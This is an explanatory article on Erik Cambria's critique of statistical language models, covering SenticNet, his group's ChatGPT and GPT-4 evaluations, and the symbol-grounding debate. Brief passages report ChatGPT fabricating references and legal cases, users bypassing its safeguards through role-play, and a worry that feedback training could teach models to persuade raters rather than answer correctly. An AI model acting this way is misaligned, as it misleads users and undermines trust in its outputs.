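# Erik Cambria's critique of purely statistical large language models

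## Cambria's position before ChatGPT (to late 2022)

Erik Cambria is a professor of artificial intelligence at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore and a long-standing critic of language technology that relies on statistics alone. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn which words tend to occur together from enormous amounts of text. Cambria holds that such systems lack common sense, that they don't connect words to the things they stand for, and that nobody can inspect how they reach an answer.

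He came to this view through research on common sense. As a PhD student he joined the Common Sense Computing Initiative at the MIT Media Lab in 2008, and ten years later he told Fintech News Singapore that his interests had not changed since. Commonsense knowledge is the everyday facts that speakers assume and seldom state, such as that a chair is for sitting on. The Media Lab collected these facts through a website, Open Mind Common Sense, where volunteers answered questions like "what is a bed used for?" Answers that came up often enough went into ConceptNet, a network of concepts linked by relations, such as "beer is a drink". Cambria told OpenGov Asia that seeing this collection gave him the idea of using it for sentiment analysis, which means working out from a text how people feel about something.

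The result was SenticNet, a knowledge base that ties commonsense concepts to emotions. It grew from about 6,000 concepts in its first version, in 2010, to 300,000 in its seventh, in 2022, according to the *SenticNet* page of sentibank, an open library of sentiment dictionaries.

Cambria also founded companies based on this research. SenticNet's *Sentic Team* page lists two of them. One, also called SenticNet, sells sentiment analysis to businesses, and the other, finaXai, sells financial insights that it advertises as fully explainable. In the Fintech News Singapore interview, he described his company's product as "a hybrid AI" and, in the same answer, dismissed machine learning on its own as a way to make a "good guess". Selling the kind of system he recommends doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to give extra weight to tests by outsiders where they exist.

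### How a language model learns, and the symbolic alternative

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that turn one list of numbers into another. The weights start out random. Training software splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds the network the tokens so far, and the network gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After billions of rounds the network predicts well, which requires it to absorb a great deal of grammar and fact. This knowledge is stored in the weights, which are hard to interpret because they were set by training rather than written by people.

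Auto-regressive models, including those behind ChatGPT, predict each token from the ones before it. *SenticNet 7* (Cambria, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the fullest statement of Cambria's position before ChatGPT, describes two alternatives. BERT, a Google model, fills in tokens that have been blanked out. XLNet, a model from 2019, predicts all the tokens but in random order, so it learns from the words on both sides of a gap.

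Researchers call AI of this kind subsymbolic because it stores what it has learned as numbers. Symbolic AI, the older tradition, uses explicit concepts, rules and relations that people can read and edit. Cambria and colleagues write that most statistical models would label the sentence "Roberta murdered Elmo" negative simply because "murdered" usually appears in negative sentences. SenticNet 7 reaches the same label through a chain of definitions, in which to murder is to kill a person, to kill is to end a life, and ending a life brings fear, anger and sadness. The symbolic method is no more accurate on this sentence, but a person can check its reasoning and correct it if it is wrong.

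An obvious weakness of symbolic AI is that people have to write the rules. Cambria and colleagues give this as a main reason researchers abandoned conceptual dependency theory, Roger Schank's 1972 scheme for representing meaning with a small set of basic concepts. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbolic knowledge or reasoning. In Cambria's version, the networks do the laborious part, and the result is still symbolic.

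At this stage, Cambria argued against leaving everything to the neural network mostly by analogy. In *Symbolic and Subsymbolic AI for Sentiment Analysis*, a talk to a business audience in Singapore, he said that researchers mostly teach machines "word co-occurrence frequencies", and compared this to teaching someone to snowboard using only videos. He told Fintech News Singapore that people know not to jump out of a window without having tried it. The window example seems weaker, because people learn about this danger largely from others, and text contains many such warnings. The snowboarding comparison is harder to answer because it concerns experience that words may not convey.

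### The five limitations

Cambria and colleagues presented SenticNet 7 in Marseille in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They named five key problems with AI at the time: dependency, reproducibility, trustworthiness, interpretability and explainability. They explained each problem mainly by describing their proposed solution, and Cambria's earlier work helps clarify what they left unexplained.

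Dependency means that machine learning needs a lot of training data and that what it learns stays tied to one domain. A classifier trained on film reviews may do badly on phone reviews. SenticNet 7 needs no labelled examples, and the paper describes it as domain-independent. Reproducibility is a problem because a different training run, or a small change in the settings, leads to different results. In his Singapore talk, Cambria blamed part of this on academic pressure to publish, which leads some researchers to keep adjusting an algorithm until its accuracy rises by a few percent. The proposed solution is a system whose reasoning steps people can record and repeat.

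Cambria uses "interpretability" to mean how far users can understand a model's inner workings, and "explainability" to mean the model's ability to describe how it reached a particular decision, so that a user can correct it. SenticNet 7 seeks interpretability by showing how it generalises words into broader concepts, and explainability by tying each label to emotions and the words that evoked them. In Cambria's favourite example of what goes wrong without these properties, a company trains a network on good and bad CVs and then uses it to sort new ones. The network may treat sex or race as an important feature without anyone being able to tell.

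The argument for trustworthiness is the least developed. SenticNet 7 is described as trustworthy because each positive or negative label comes with a confidence score between 0 and 100%. Ordinary neural classifiers also produce a probability with each label, so having a score does not by itself separate Cambria's system from those he criticises. The score helps only if it matches how often the system is right.

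*Ten Years of Sentic Computing* (Susanto, Cambria and colleagues, 2021) contains an earlier version of the list with three items, dependency, consistency and transparency. Cambria's Singapore talk used the same three. Consistency looks like an early name for reproducibility, and transparency seems to have split into interpretability and explainability. So the critique is several years older than ChatGPT, and Cambria first aimed it at machine learning in general, when most systems did one task after training on examples of that task. Dependency fits those systems better than it fits a chatbot that will attempt almost any task from an instruction.

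The 2022 paper also makes a broader criticism, suggesting that much AI research should be called "pareidoliac" rather than artificial intelligence, after pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in clouds. On this view, people build systems that mimic intelligent behaviour and then read intelligence into them.

### How SenticNet 7 works

The system performs polarity detection, which means deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Susanto and colleagues describe a first layer of processing that reduces inflected words to their base forms. If one customer writes that she "bought" a phone and another mentions "purchasing" one, "bought" becomes "buy" and "purchasing" becomes "purchase". The next stage has to group these two different words together.

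For this the group uses XLNet, after further training on a large collection of English web pages. They take phrases from ConceptNet, each with a sample sentence, and remove one word, the target. XLNet converts what remains of the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it in a space where similar items lie close together. It does the same for the target word and for every candidate that might replace it. Each candidate then gets a score:

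score(w) = cos(w, p) · cos(w, c) · cos(XLNet(c, w), XLNet(c, p))

Here p is the target word, c is the surrounding context and w is the candidate. The cosine measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction, with values close to 1 for a near match. The first term measures how closely the candidate resembles the target, the second how well it suits the context, and the third how similar the whole sentence remains after the swap. Because the terms multiply, a candidate has to do well on all of them. "Drop" goes well with a phone, but it should score poorly as a replacement for "buy".

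High-scoring words form a group that represents a conceptual primitive, a basic concept that covers many words and phrases with roughly the same meaning. For instance, "welcome", "agree" and "embrace" fall under ACCEPT.

This method has a flaw that supports Cambria's complaint about statistics. "He accepted the job" and "he rejected the job" differ in a single word, so a system that compares words by their contexts tends to group "accept" with "reject", although they carry opposite feelings. To separate them, Cambria's group returns to ConceptNet and scores pairs of concepts by their links to 24 emotion nodes. The score combines several standard measures of how closely two nodes connect, such as the number of neighbours they share, and an automatic search sets the weight of each measure. This fix is also statistical, but it uses a network of facts that volunteers supplied rather than raw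 text alone.

The group names each set after its most representative word and pairs it with its opposite, ACCEPT with REJECT. Then logic takes over. SenticNet's *Sentic Computing* page gives the definition for the two customers and their phones:

BUY(x) = GET(x) ∧ GIVE($)

Buying something means getting it and giving money. GET is defined as !HAVE(x) → HAVE(x), where the exclamation mark means "not" and the arrow marks a change over time, so the buyer goes from not having the item to having it. HAVE is a superprimitive, the lowest level, and an earlier version of SenticNet's *Sentic Computing* page defines it as an object existing at a subject. "Bought" and "purchasing" therefore reduce to the same few facts, which anyone can read.

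One thing Cambria finds missing in statistical systems is symbol grounding, the connection between a symbol, such as a word, and what it stands for in the world. Yet the primitive HAVE is also just a symbol, and a computer has no more experience of having a phone than of buying one. In *SenticNet 6*, Cambria, Li and colleagues (2020) concede that their method does not solve the grounding problem, though they believe it reduces it a good deal. They start with sentiment because a sentiment system need not define what a thing really is, only which emotions it evokes, and the set of emotion categories is finite. For language in general, they write, the set of primitives may be infinite. Success at sentiment would therefore be only modest evidence for the same approach to language as a whole. At that time, people also still broke primitives down into superprimitives by hand.

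### Reading off polarity, and the test results

SenticNet 7 takes polarity from the last step in the chain. In the murder example, it moves from MURDER to KILL, then to DEACTIVATE, and finally to TERMINATE, the superprimitive for passing out of existence. TERMINATE carries fear and anger towards whoever did it, and sadness towards whoever suffered it. The Hourglass of Emotions, the group's scheme for classifying feelings, counts all three as negative, so both Roberta and Elmo receive a negative label. The system stores the result under MURDER for speed, but a user can unfold the steps at any time.

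The method interprets phrases by combining their parts, so "help buddy" and "stand up for homeboy" both become SUPPORT(FRIEND), which is positive, and nobody has to enter the two phrases in a dictionary. The better argument for the method comes from positive phrases made of negative words, such as "lessen agony" and "diminish suffering". Cambria and colleagues say that a purely statistical approach would classify these as negative, whereas DECREASE(PAIN) comes out positive. This is a fair criticism of programs that count words, but it is much less clear that it applies to a network like XLNet, which processes each word in context.

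Separate rules handle sentence structure. "Expensive but nice" and "nice but expensive" contain the same words, yet the first leans towards buying and the second against it, so a rule for "but" gives the whole phrase the polarity of whatever follows it. Cambria's Singapore slides compare SenticNet with a rival system from Stanford on ten such sentences, including "I doubt that he is good", which SenticNet marked negative and the rival positive. SenticNet did better on all ten. Cambria chose the sentences, so they illustrate a type of error but don't show how common it is.

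The larger test compared SenticNet 7 with 20 popular sentiment dictionaries on ten datasets. These included the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences from film reviews, and material from SemEval, a series of public competitions in language analysis. sentibank reports that SenticNet 7 was the most accurate, scoring between 77.04% and 90.08% depending on the dataset. The task was to classify text as positive or negative, ignoring neutral labels, which is easier than sorting the mixed material a company would collect. *Emotions in the Loop* (2025), a survey of affective computing (the field that builds systems to recognise or express emotion), describes the same comparison and accepts the group's conclusion that the method is transparent and trustworthy.

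The accuracy figures show only that SenticNet 7 was the best dictionary in the test, since all 20 rivals were also dictionaries. They don't show how it would compare with a good neural classifier, and the paper itself credits deep learning with "remarkable accuracy" in sentiment analysis. They also don't measure whether people find the system's reasoning easier to follow, which was its main selling point.

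### A critic who uses language models

XLNet, a language model, finds the words that belong together, and Cambria and colleagues list auto-regressive language models among their tools in the paper's abstract. Earlier versions of SenticNet also adopted the neural methods then current in the field. The fifth, in 2018, used recurrent neural networks, and the sixth used BERT. Cambria objects to "relying solely on machine learning", as he put it to Fintech News Singapore, but he has never proposed abandoning it.

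Cambria and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most hybrid systems turn logic into numbers for a neural network to work with. SenticNet does the reverse, using the network to fill a knowledge base with entries that a person can read. XLNet's mistakes can still get into the knowledge base. If the model puts a word in the wrong group, the word inherits the wrong definition and perhaps the wrong polarity, but because the entry is readable, someone can find the mistake and fix it.

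## Testing ChatGPT and GPT-4 (2023)

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Users could give it a task without any training examples, which researchers call zero-shot use. In *Will Affective Computing Emerge from Foundation Models and General AI?*, Amin, Cambria and Schuller (2023) asked whether anyone would still need to train a separate model for each task. Their study appeared in a magazine section that Cambria edits.

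### The first evaluation

The team tested ChatGPT on three tasks. ChatGPT had to label tweets as positive or negative, decide whether the writer of a Reddit post showed suicidal tendencies, and judge a speaker's personality from the transcript of a 15-second video. In the third task, it answered "high" or "low" for each of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

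ChatGPT had no API yet, so the researchers typed in every question by hand and got only about 25 to 35 answers an hour. This limited the tests to 359 tweets, 496 posts and 509 transcripts (the paper's section on limitations gives slightly different totals). They asked ChatGPT for a "guess" and added that it didn't have to be correct, because otherwise it often replied that it had too little information.

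They compared it with three models trained on examples of each task. Bag of words only counts words. Word2Vec averages the embeddings of the words in a text. RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, produces an embedding of the whole text, and a small network learns to turn this into a label. The training sets contained 1.4 million tweets, 138,000 posts and 6,000 transcripts. The last column of the table below shows the score, calculated from the paper's counts, for always giving the more common answer.

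| Accuracy (%) | ChatGPT | RoBERTa | Word2Vec | Bag of words | Always the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 85.5 | 85.0 | 79.4 | 82.5 | 50.7 |
| Suicidal tendency | 92.7 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 66.7 |
| Openness | 46.6 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 59.7 | 65.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 57.4 | 63.7 | 62.7 | 55.6 | 56.2 |
| Extraversion | 55.2 | 66.0 | 59.9 | 55.2 | 58.0 |
| Agreeableness | 44.8 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 58.5 | 66.8 |
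| Neuroticism | 47.2 | 62.1 | 56.8 | 56.0 | 53.8 |

Cambria, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reprinted these results in *SenticNet 8* to compare them with their own new system. They list ChatGPT at 85.51% and RoBERTa at 85.07% on sentiment, 92.71% and 97.43% on suicidal tendency, and 46.62% and 66.03% on openness. These match the 2023 figures when truncated to one decimal place. The second decimal is hard to account for, since no whole number of correct answers out of 496 gives 97.43%, but the discrepancy is too small to matter here.

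Neither ChatGPT nor RoBERTa could tell open speakers from the rest, although RoBERTa's accuracy on openness was 19 points higher. Viewers had rated 333 of the 509 speakers high, so a program that always answered "high" would be right 65.4% of the time, and RoBERTa barely beat that. Amin and colleagues also report unweighted average recall (UAR), the share of each class that a model identifies correctly, averaged with equal weight for every class. With two classes, a program that always gives the same answer gets 50%. On openness, ChatGPT scored 50.1% and RoBERTa 50.9%. RoBERTa's UAR was clearly higher than ChatGPT's on extraversion (62.3% against 54.0%) and neuroticism (61.2% against 49.1%).

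A model's lead on these tests, even if real, may have little to do with understanding people. The personality ratings came from viewers who could see and hear the speakers, while the models had only the words. The suicide test labeled posts by forum, counting those from "SuicideWatch" and "depression" as suicidal and those from "teenagers" as not. RoBERTa had 138,000 examples from which to learn how these forums differ, while ChatGPT had none. A method that counted words matched ChatGPT's score.

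Amin and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was a decent generalist model but that specialised models were still the best choice for a single task. They also suggested that models like it could make collecting data for each task "increasingly obsolete", a considerable concession given Cambria's complaint about dependency. The comparison included no symbolic system, and the best performer, RoBERTa, is itself a statistical language model, so the result does not support adding symbolic knowledge.

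### Thirteen tasks

OpenAI then gave programs access to ChatGPT, which allowed a much larger test. *A Wide Evaluation of ChatGPT on Affective Computing Tasks* (Amin, Mao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4 on thirteen tasks, divided into 34 set-ups. Each prompt told the model that it was an expert in the task and must not explain its answer.

Some tasks, such as rating how angry a text is, require a score rather than a label. A model that has never seen the scale can't interpret a score of 0.6, so the researchers showed it two texts and asked which was angrier. They compared ChatGPT and GPT-4 with two small recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. One was trained from scratch with a vocabulary of the 2,000 most common words in its training data, and the other took RoBERTa's embeddings as input.

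| Accuracy (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Network from scratch | Network with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 80.5 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 88.7 |
| Which text is more joyful | 74.1 | 78.5 | 66.5 | 75.4 |
| Toxic comments | 87.4 | 89.3 | 81.9 | 85.2 |
| Suicidal tendency | 89.5 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 98.4 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 59.1 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 90.7 |
| Subjective or objective | 59.6 | 88.4 | 87.3 | 95.6 |
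| Which tweet got more retweets | 51.9 | 54.2 | 71.0 | 79.2 |

The RoBERTa network had the highest accuracy in 22 of the 34 set-ups, GPT-4 in seven, GPT-3.5 in three and the network trained from scratch in two. RoBERTa had the highest UAR in 23 and GPT-4 in the other eleven. GPT-4 did best at ranking emotions and spotting toxic comments. It came last at picking out which parts of a product or restaurant a review discusses. The researchers looked at some of its answers and found that it had usually identified the right phrase but included too many surrounding words, which is mostly a failure to match the expected format.

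In the later journal version, Amin and colleagues argue that the pattern depends on whether the signal is explicit in the text. A model trained to predict the next word learns which words go with anger or joy, and OpenAI had also tuned its models to recognise toxic language. Sarcasm, personality and popularity are implicit, and people often disagree about them. This explanation seems broadly right, but it doesn't fit subjectivity very well. The researchers class subjectivity as implicit, yet accuracy on it rose from 59.6% with GPT-3.5 to 88.4% with GPT-4.

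The sarcasm result is also weaker evidence against the models than it looks. The headlines came from The Onion, a satirical site, and HuffPost, a news site, so a network trained on 18,709 examples could score well by learning each site's style. Retweets depend heavily on who posted the tweet, which the models weren't told.

The researchers deliberately kept the competing networks simple, because it would not have been surprising if ChatGPT lost to the best specialised systems. They still advised using specialised models, but they expected future general models to replace them in many affective tasks.

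Amin, Cambria and Schuller (2023), in *Can ChatGPT's Responses Boost Traditional Natural Language Processing?*, combined the two approaches by asking ChatGPT for a guess with a short explanation and training classifiers on its reply as well as on the original text. Accuracy on sentiment rose from 77.83% with RoBERTa alone to 82.60% with the best combination, and on suicidal tendency from 95.37% to 96.17%, but accuracy on personality did not improve. So ChatGPT could add information that the trained models had missed, at least on tasks where its own answers were good.

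### GPTEval: a survey of other people's tests

In *GPTEval* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), Cambria's group also surveyed other researchers' assessments of ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to its slides, the survey covered 49 papers published between January and August 2023, spanning 81 tasks.

The survey is fairly positive about ChatGPT's language skills. Expert translators overwhelmingly preferred its translations of whole paragraphs to Google Translate's. ChatGPT was weaker at summarising, where specialised systems beat it, and at humour. About 90% of 1,008 jokes it produced were repeats of the same 25. Its accuracy on reasoning questions depended on the type of problem. It got 56 of 60 questions right when it had to apply a general rule to a case, but only 33 of 60 when it had to infer a rule from examples.

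The results on scientific knowledge were just as uneven. ChatGPT passed only 6 of 17 sets of graduate-level mathematics questions. On a computer science exam, GPT-4 scored 24 points out of 40, against an average of 23.9 for 200 students. In another study, 102 physics students compared ChatGPT's answers with an expert's. All of ChatGPT's answers were wrong or misleading in some way, yet on a difficult question the students rated them as accurate as the expert's.

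Mao and colleagues see this as an ethical problem, since fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. ChatGPT also invented references and legal cases. Such fluent but false or unsupported output is called hallucination. ChatGPT showed less gender and racial bias than earlier models, and only 0.5% of its replies to provocative prompts were toxic. However, users could get around its safeguards by asking it to play a role.

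The survey is most useful for showing how these tests go wrong. OpenAI kept updating ChatGPT, so two studies of the same task might have tested different models. The training data might also have included the test questions. Results depended heavily on prompts. An early study found ChatGPT far behind the best translation systems, but later studies with better prompts found it competitive for widely spoken languages. Another team announced that GPT-4 had solved MIT's whole mathematics and computer science curriculum, but the team had wrongly relied on GPT-4 to mark the answers.

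Several of these criticisms apply to the tests Cambria co-wrote. Mao and colleagues point out that specialised systems often have an unfair advantage because researchers test them on the same kind of data they were trained on, as was the case with RoBERTa. They also note that GPT models often do better when prompted to think step by step, which wasn't possible in the thirteen-task evaluation because its prompts allowed only the final answer.

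### Metaphor in ChatGPT and in people

GPTEval recommends tests that aren't tied to a particular task, like the indirect tests psychologists use, such as word association. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2024) carried out such a test in *A Comparative Analysis of Metaphorical Cognition in ChatGPT and Human Minds*. They used an existing collection of answers from people and ChatGPT to the same questions, which covered finance, medicine, computer science and general topics. They could use 24,058 of the questions.

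Their program, MetaPro, finds metaphors and works out which concept stands for which. In "she devoured his novels", it replaces "devoured" with "enjoyed" and records that the writer describes PLEASURE as a BODILY PROCESS. Three psychology students checked 263 of these pairings and judged 219 (83%) correct.

MetaPro found 391,790 metaphors in the human answers and 179,274 in ChatGPT's. The two sets shared many of their most common pairings, though their top-ten lists for medicine did not overlap. Mao and colleagues conclude that the overall patterns are "not significantly different", but that humans draw on a wider range of concepts and are more creative.

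Neither conclusion is very secure. Mao and colleagues base the overall comparison on a plot of the concepts rather than a statistical test. The human answers also contained more than twice as many metaphors as ChatGPT's and came from many different people, so they would probably show more variety even if each person were no more inventive than ChatGPT. The study is a reasonable warning against training new models on text from a single source, which is how Mao and colleagues use it, but it is barely relevant to common sense.

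### Did ChatGPT lack common sense?

Most of the results above don't address this question. When RoBERTa beats ChatGPT at labelling posts or headlines, it shows that training on a task helps with that task, not that RoBERTa has more common sense.

The evidence in GPTEval's section on commonsense reasoning is better, but mixed. In one study, ChatGPT answered 80 of 90 commonsense questions correctly and usually explained its answers well. Other studies found that models trained on such questions still scored higher, which again shows only the value of training. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that the standard tests were badly flawed and left out much of common sense, and he collected examples of ChatGPT failing at simple reasoning about physical objects. Another study found that ChatGPT's commonsense performance dropped sharply in languages other than English. Davis's examples and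 the language results support Cambria, since someone who knows that a dropped glass breaks should know it in every language they speak. However, GPT-4 did well on a few physical problems in another study. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet tested the models' common sense thoroughly.

Mao and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. The first is that next-word prediction teaches a model what is right but not what is wrong. A model learns that flying animals with wings are likely birds and that penguins are birds with wings, so it may say that penguins fly. This explanation is too simple, because raising the probability of the correct next word necessarily lowers the probability of the others. The second, stronger explanation is that a language model doesn't store facts separately from the wording in which it learned them, so rewording a question can always turn a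 right answer into a wrong one. More training makes this rarer, but Mao and colleagues think a real fix may need a hybrid system that stores facts separately from their wording.

Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scores 39.7% on *BrainBench* (2026), a test of everyday commonsense reasoning. GPT-5.4 scores 70.7%, or 74.0% when it reasons before answering, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 80.3% with reasoning. Models still average only 40% on the two hardest types of question.

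SimpleBench was designed to expose models' lack of common sense. It has more than 200 questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions, meant to be easy for people and hard for models. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with 76.4%, according to SimpleBench's published rankings. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% (Tabbit, 2026), above the human average of 83.7%. That average comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each, so the three-point gap means little, but models now do about as well as people on the test.

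The gap on emotions has also narrowed since earlier studies. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) compares zero-shot models with specially trained ones on ten datasets and finds an average difference of about one point. The test used only four broad emotion classes, which may have helped the zero-shot models. Differences on individual datasets were still large, with each kind of model well ahead on some.

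Language models still have difficulty inferring personality. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) covers GPT-4.1 Mini, used with prompts alone, and several models trained for the task. Most models' predictions, trained or not, agreed only weakly with the speakers' measured personality scores. ChatGPT's poor results in 2023 may therefore be partly due to how little a short transcript reveals about the speaker.

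## The argument for hybrid systems: the seven pillars and SenticNet 8 (late 2023 to 2024)

In *Seven Pillars for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published a year after ChatGPT came out, Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2023) set out what they think researchers should build instead. They accept that ChatGPT gives detailed and original answers, but deny that it understands language. They also revive the 2022 label "pareidoliac" for AI that only looks intelligent, which they say has risen partly because most technology companies only want products that customers consider intelligent.

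They also complain that deep learning has pushed people out of the process. Engineers once chose by hand which features of the data a neural network should use. Deep networks find their own, which takes less work and is more effective, but they have no common sense to guide the choice. Cambria and his colleagues say we would have no way of knowing if the CV-sorting network favoured men just because most successful candidates in its training data were men. That goes too far, because an employer can submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the results. But this only catches biases that somebody thought to test for, so a system with readable reasoning would still have an advantage.

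### The seven pillars

The pillars are features that Cambria and colleagues want future AI to have:

- Multidisciplinarity: AI should draw on linguistics, psychology, ethics and other fields, because mathematical methods capture common patterns in language but often miss rare ones.
- Task decomposition: a system should solve the parts of a task separately. Sentiment analysis has 15 parts by the group's count, such as working out which sense of a word applies and recognising metaphors.
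- Parallel analogy, an idea from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky: a system should keep several representations of a problem, so that it can switch when one fails. Joy and sadness are similar as emotions, for example, but opposite in polarity.
- Symbol grounding: a system should connect words to what they stand for.
- Similarity measure: researchers need better ways to compare embeddings than cosine or straight-line distance, which ignore the shape of the space.
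- Intention awareness: a system should work out what users want and why. It should also know enough about human wishes not to wipe out humanity while trying to stop climate change.
- Trustworthiness: people should be able to rely on a system to do what they intend, which for Cambria and colleagues includes interpretability and explainability.

Most of the seven pillars are aims rather than methods, and few researchers would object to them. Task decomposition rests on a more specific claim, that a model struggles if it has to solve all the parts of a task implicitly. The group's own results count against this, since the RoBERTa network in the thirteen-task evaluation labelled tweets well without anyone dividing up the task.

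Cambria has continued to promote the pillars. His invited workshop talk *7 Pillars for the Future of AI* (Cambria, 2024) lists sarcasm detection and narrative understanding among the things AI could not yet do satisfactorily. The abstract on MIT Media Lab's *Erik Cambria Seminar* (2025) page has the same list word for word. Both repeat the abstract of the 2023 paper, so Cambria had not revised the list for newer models by June 2025.

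### Symbol grounding, the central pillar

People connect the word "apple" with the colour, taste and feel of apples they have come across, whereas a computer only processes a string of characters. Cambria and colleagues hold that no current system can grasp the full meaning of "apple" without such experiences.

They write that symbolic AI was better at grounding but could not scale, while deep learning scales but does not handle symbols. A hybrid could have both strengths. One way to build it is to turn facts from a knowledge base into embeddings and feed these into a neural network. Another, used in SenticNet, is to reduce words to primitives and define the primitives in logic. They also suggest virtual worlds, where a system could learn that nobody can walk through walls.

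The claim about symbolic AI is odd, because the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the grounding problem in 1990 as an objection to symbolic AI. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his example of trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, and a system made of symbols and rules is in the same position. Harnad did propose solving this with a hybrid system, but he wanted to connect symbols to perception, whereas SenticNet's neural networks connect words to other words.

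### The argument that text cannot supply meaning

Cambria and colleagues take their main argument against LLMs from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, who define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers want to get across), and E × I is every possible pairing of an expression with an intent. M contains only the pairs in which speakers can use the expression to convey the intent. For example, a speaker can say "Open the window!" to get the listener to open the window, and "It's stuffy in here" either for the same purpose or just to remark on the air. Understanding means recovering the intent from the expression, which listeners do by combining the conventional meaning of the words with what they know about the speaker and the situation.

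Intents are about things outside language, such as windows. A model that learns from text alone is given expressions but never intents. It can learn which expressions tend to follow which, but according to Bender and Koller it cannot learn M, the relation between expressions and intents, and more text doesn't help because it only adds expressions.

They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who message each other through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts the cable and takes one person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other person explains how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus has never seen a coconut and can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help her.

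Cambria and colleagues conclude that LLMs "will necessarily lack the relevant intentionality", that this can lead to hallucination, and that people must therefore check the models' output in critical tasks. They add that we would not trust even appropriate answers from a system that doesn't understand language. This last claim is weak, because people trust calculators, which understand nothing, on the basis of their long record of being right.

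### Replies to the argument

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, which they say assumes without showing it that meaning depends on a connection to things in the world. They think meaning comes mostly from a concept's role among other concepts. For example, "justice" doesn't refer to any object, and a postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, as long as someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. A model can learn such relations from text because people who have these concepts wrote it.

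There is some evidence for this. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which GPT-3, which had learned only from text, was shown a few colour words with their numerical codes and then did well at giving codes for new words. But they object that many different networks of concepts could be consistent, and nothing inside a network determines which one fits our world. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what it looks like, and Bender and Koller accept that models learn a useful but incomplete "reflection" of meaning. The two sides are closer than they sound, because their disagreement is partly about what to call the same partial knowledge.

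Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, question whether text is cut off from the world. They imagine Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is the false claim that he, rather than Gödel, proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so his word must refer to Peano. It does so because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. A language model trained on the same sentence might inherit the same connection. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this, since it depends on whether a model counts as part of the community. Their reply also leaves much of the octopus argument unanswered, since Luke can refer to Peano without being able to pick him out of a photograph.

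The weakest premise is that LLMs learn only from text. OpenAI also tuned ChatGPT on human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's answers, partly by whether they are true, and further training pushes the model towards answers that people would rank highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives a model the function of matching the facts, so that it misrepresents the world when it gets them wrong. They think this function, together with the model's indirect connection to the world through human writing, is enough for grounding, though they do not claim that it amounts to understanding. They also think training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, because images are just more data to predict.

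Raters reward what they believe to be true, which is one weakness of this reply. ChatGPT's wrong answers convinced the physics students in GPTEval, so a model could learn to persuade people rather than to answer correctly. Still, Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They allow that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photos, or from examples in which people have labelled how sentences relate. Their argument therefore doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT, and Cambria and colleagues don't explain why it should.

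Bender and Koller also expected a text-only system to fail a sufficiently sensitive test of conversation. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2024, Cambria and colleagues opened the SenticNet 8 paper by crediting GPT models with passing Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, and later in the paper they repeated Bender and Koller's argument. Passing a test doesn't prove understanding, but the octopus story persuades people largely because the octopus fails.

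Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, defend the sceptical side. They compare a person who consults and interprets reliable texts with a person who prompts a model and interprets its output. The model hallucinates when its output includes a claim that the first person could not have drawn from those texts. Because people have direct experience of the world and models don't, Floridi and colleagues conclude that models get around the grounding problem by using material that people have already grounded. They come close to assuming this conclusion, because their formal framework gives models no such experience from the start.

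Both sides now largely agree that any connection between a model's words and the world comes from people. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), which is more favourable to models, also holds that any reference they achieve derives from human dealings with the world. The two sides disagree about whether this indirect connection counts as a real one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

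### Did improving ChatGPT make it worse?

Cambria and colleagues also say that ChatGPT has a "short blanket dilemma": OpenAI improved it on some tasks and inadvertently made it worse at others, as someone who pulls up a short blanket uncovers their feet. Their source is a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*

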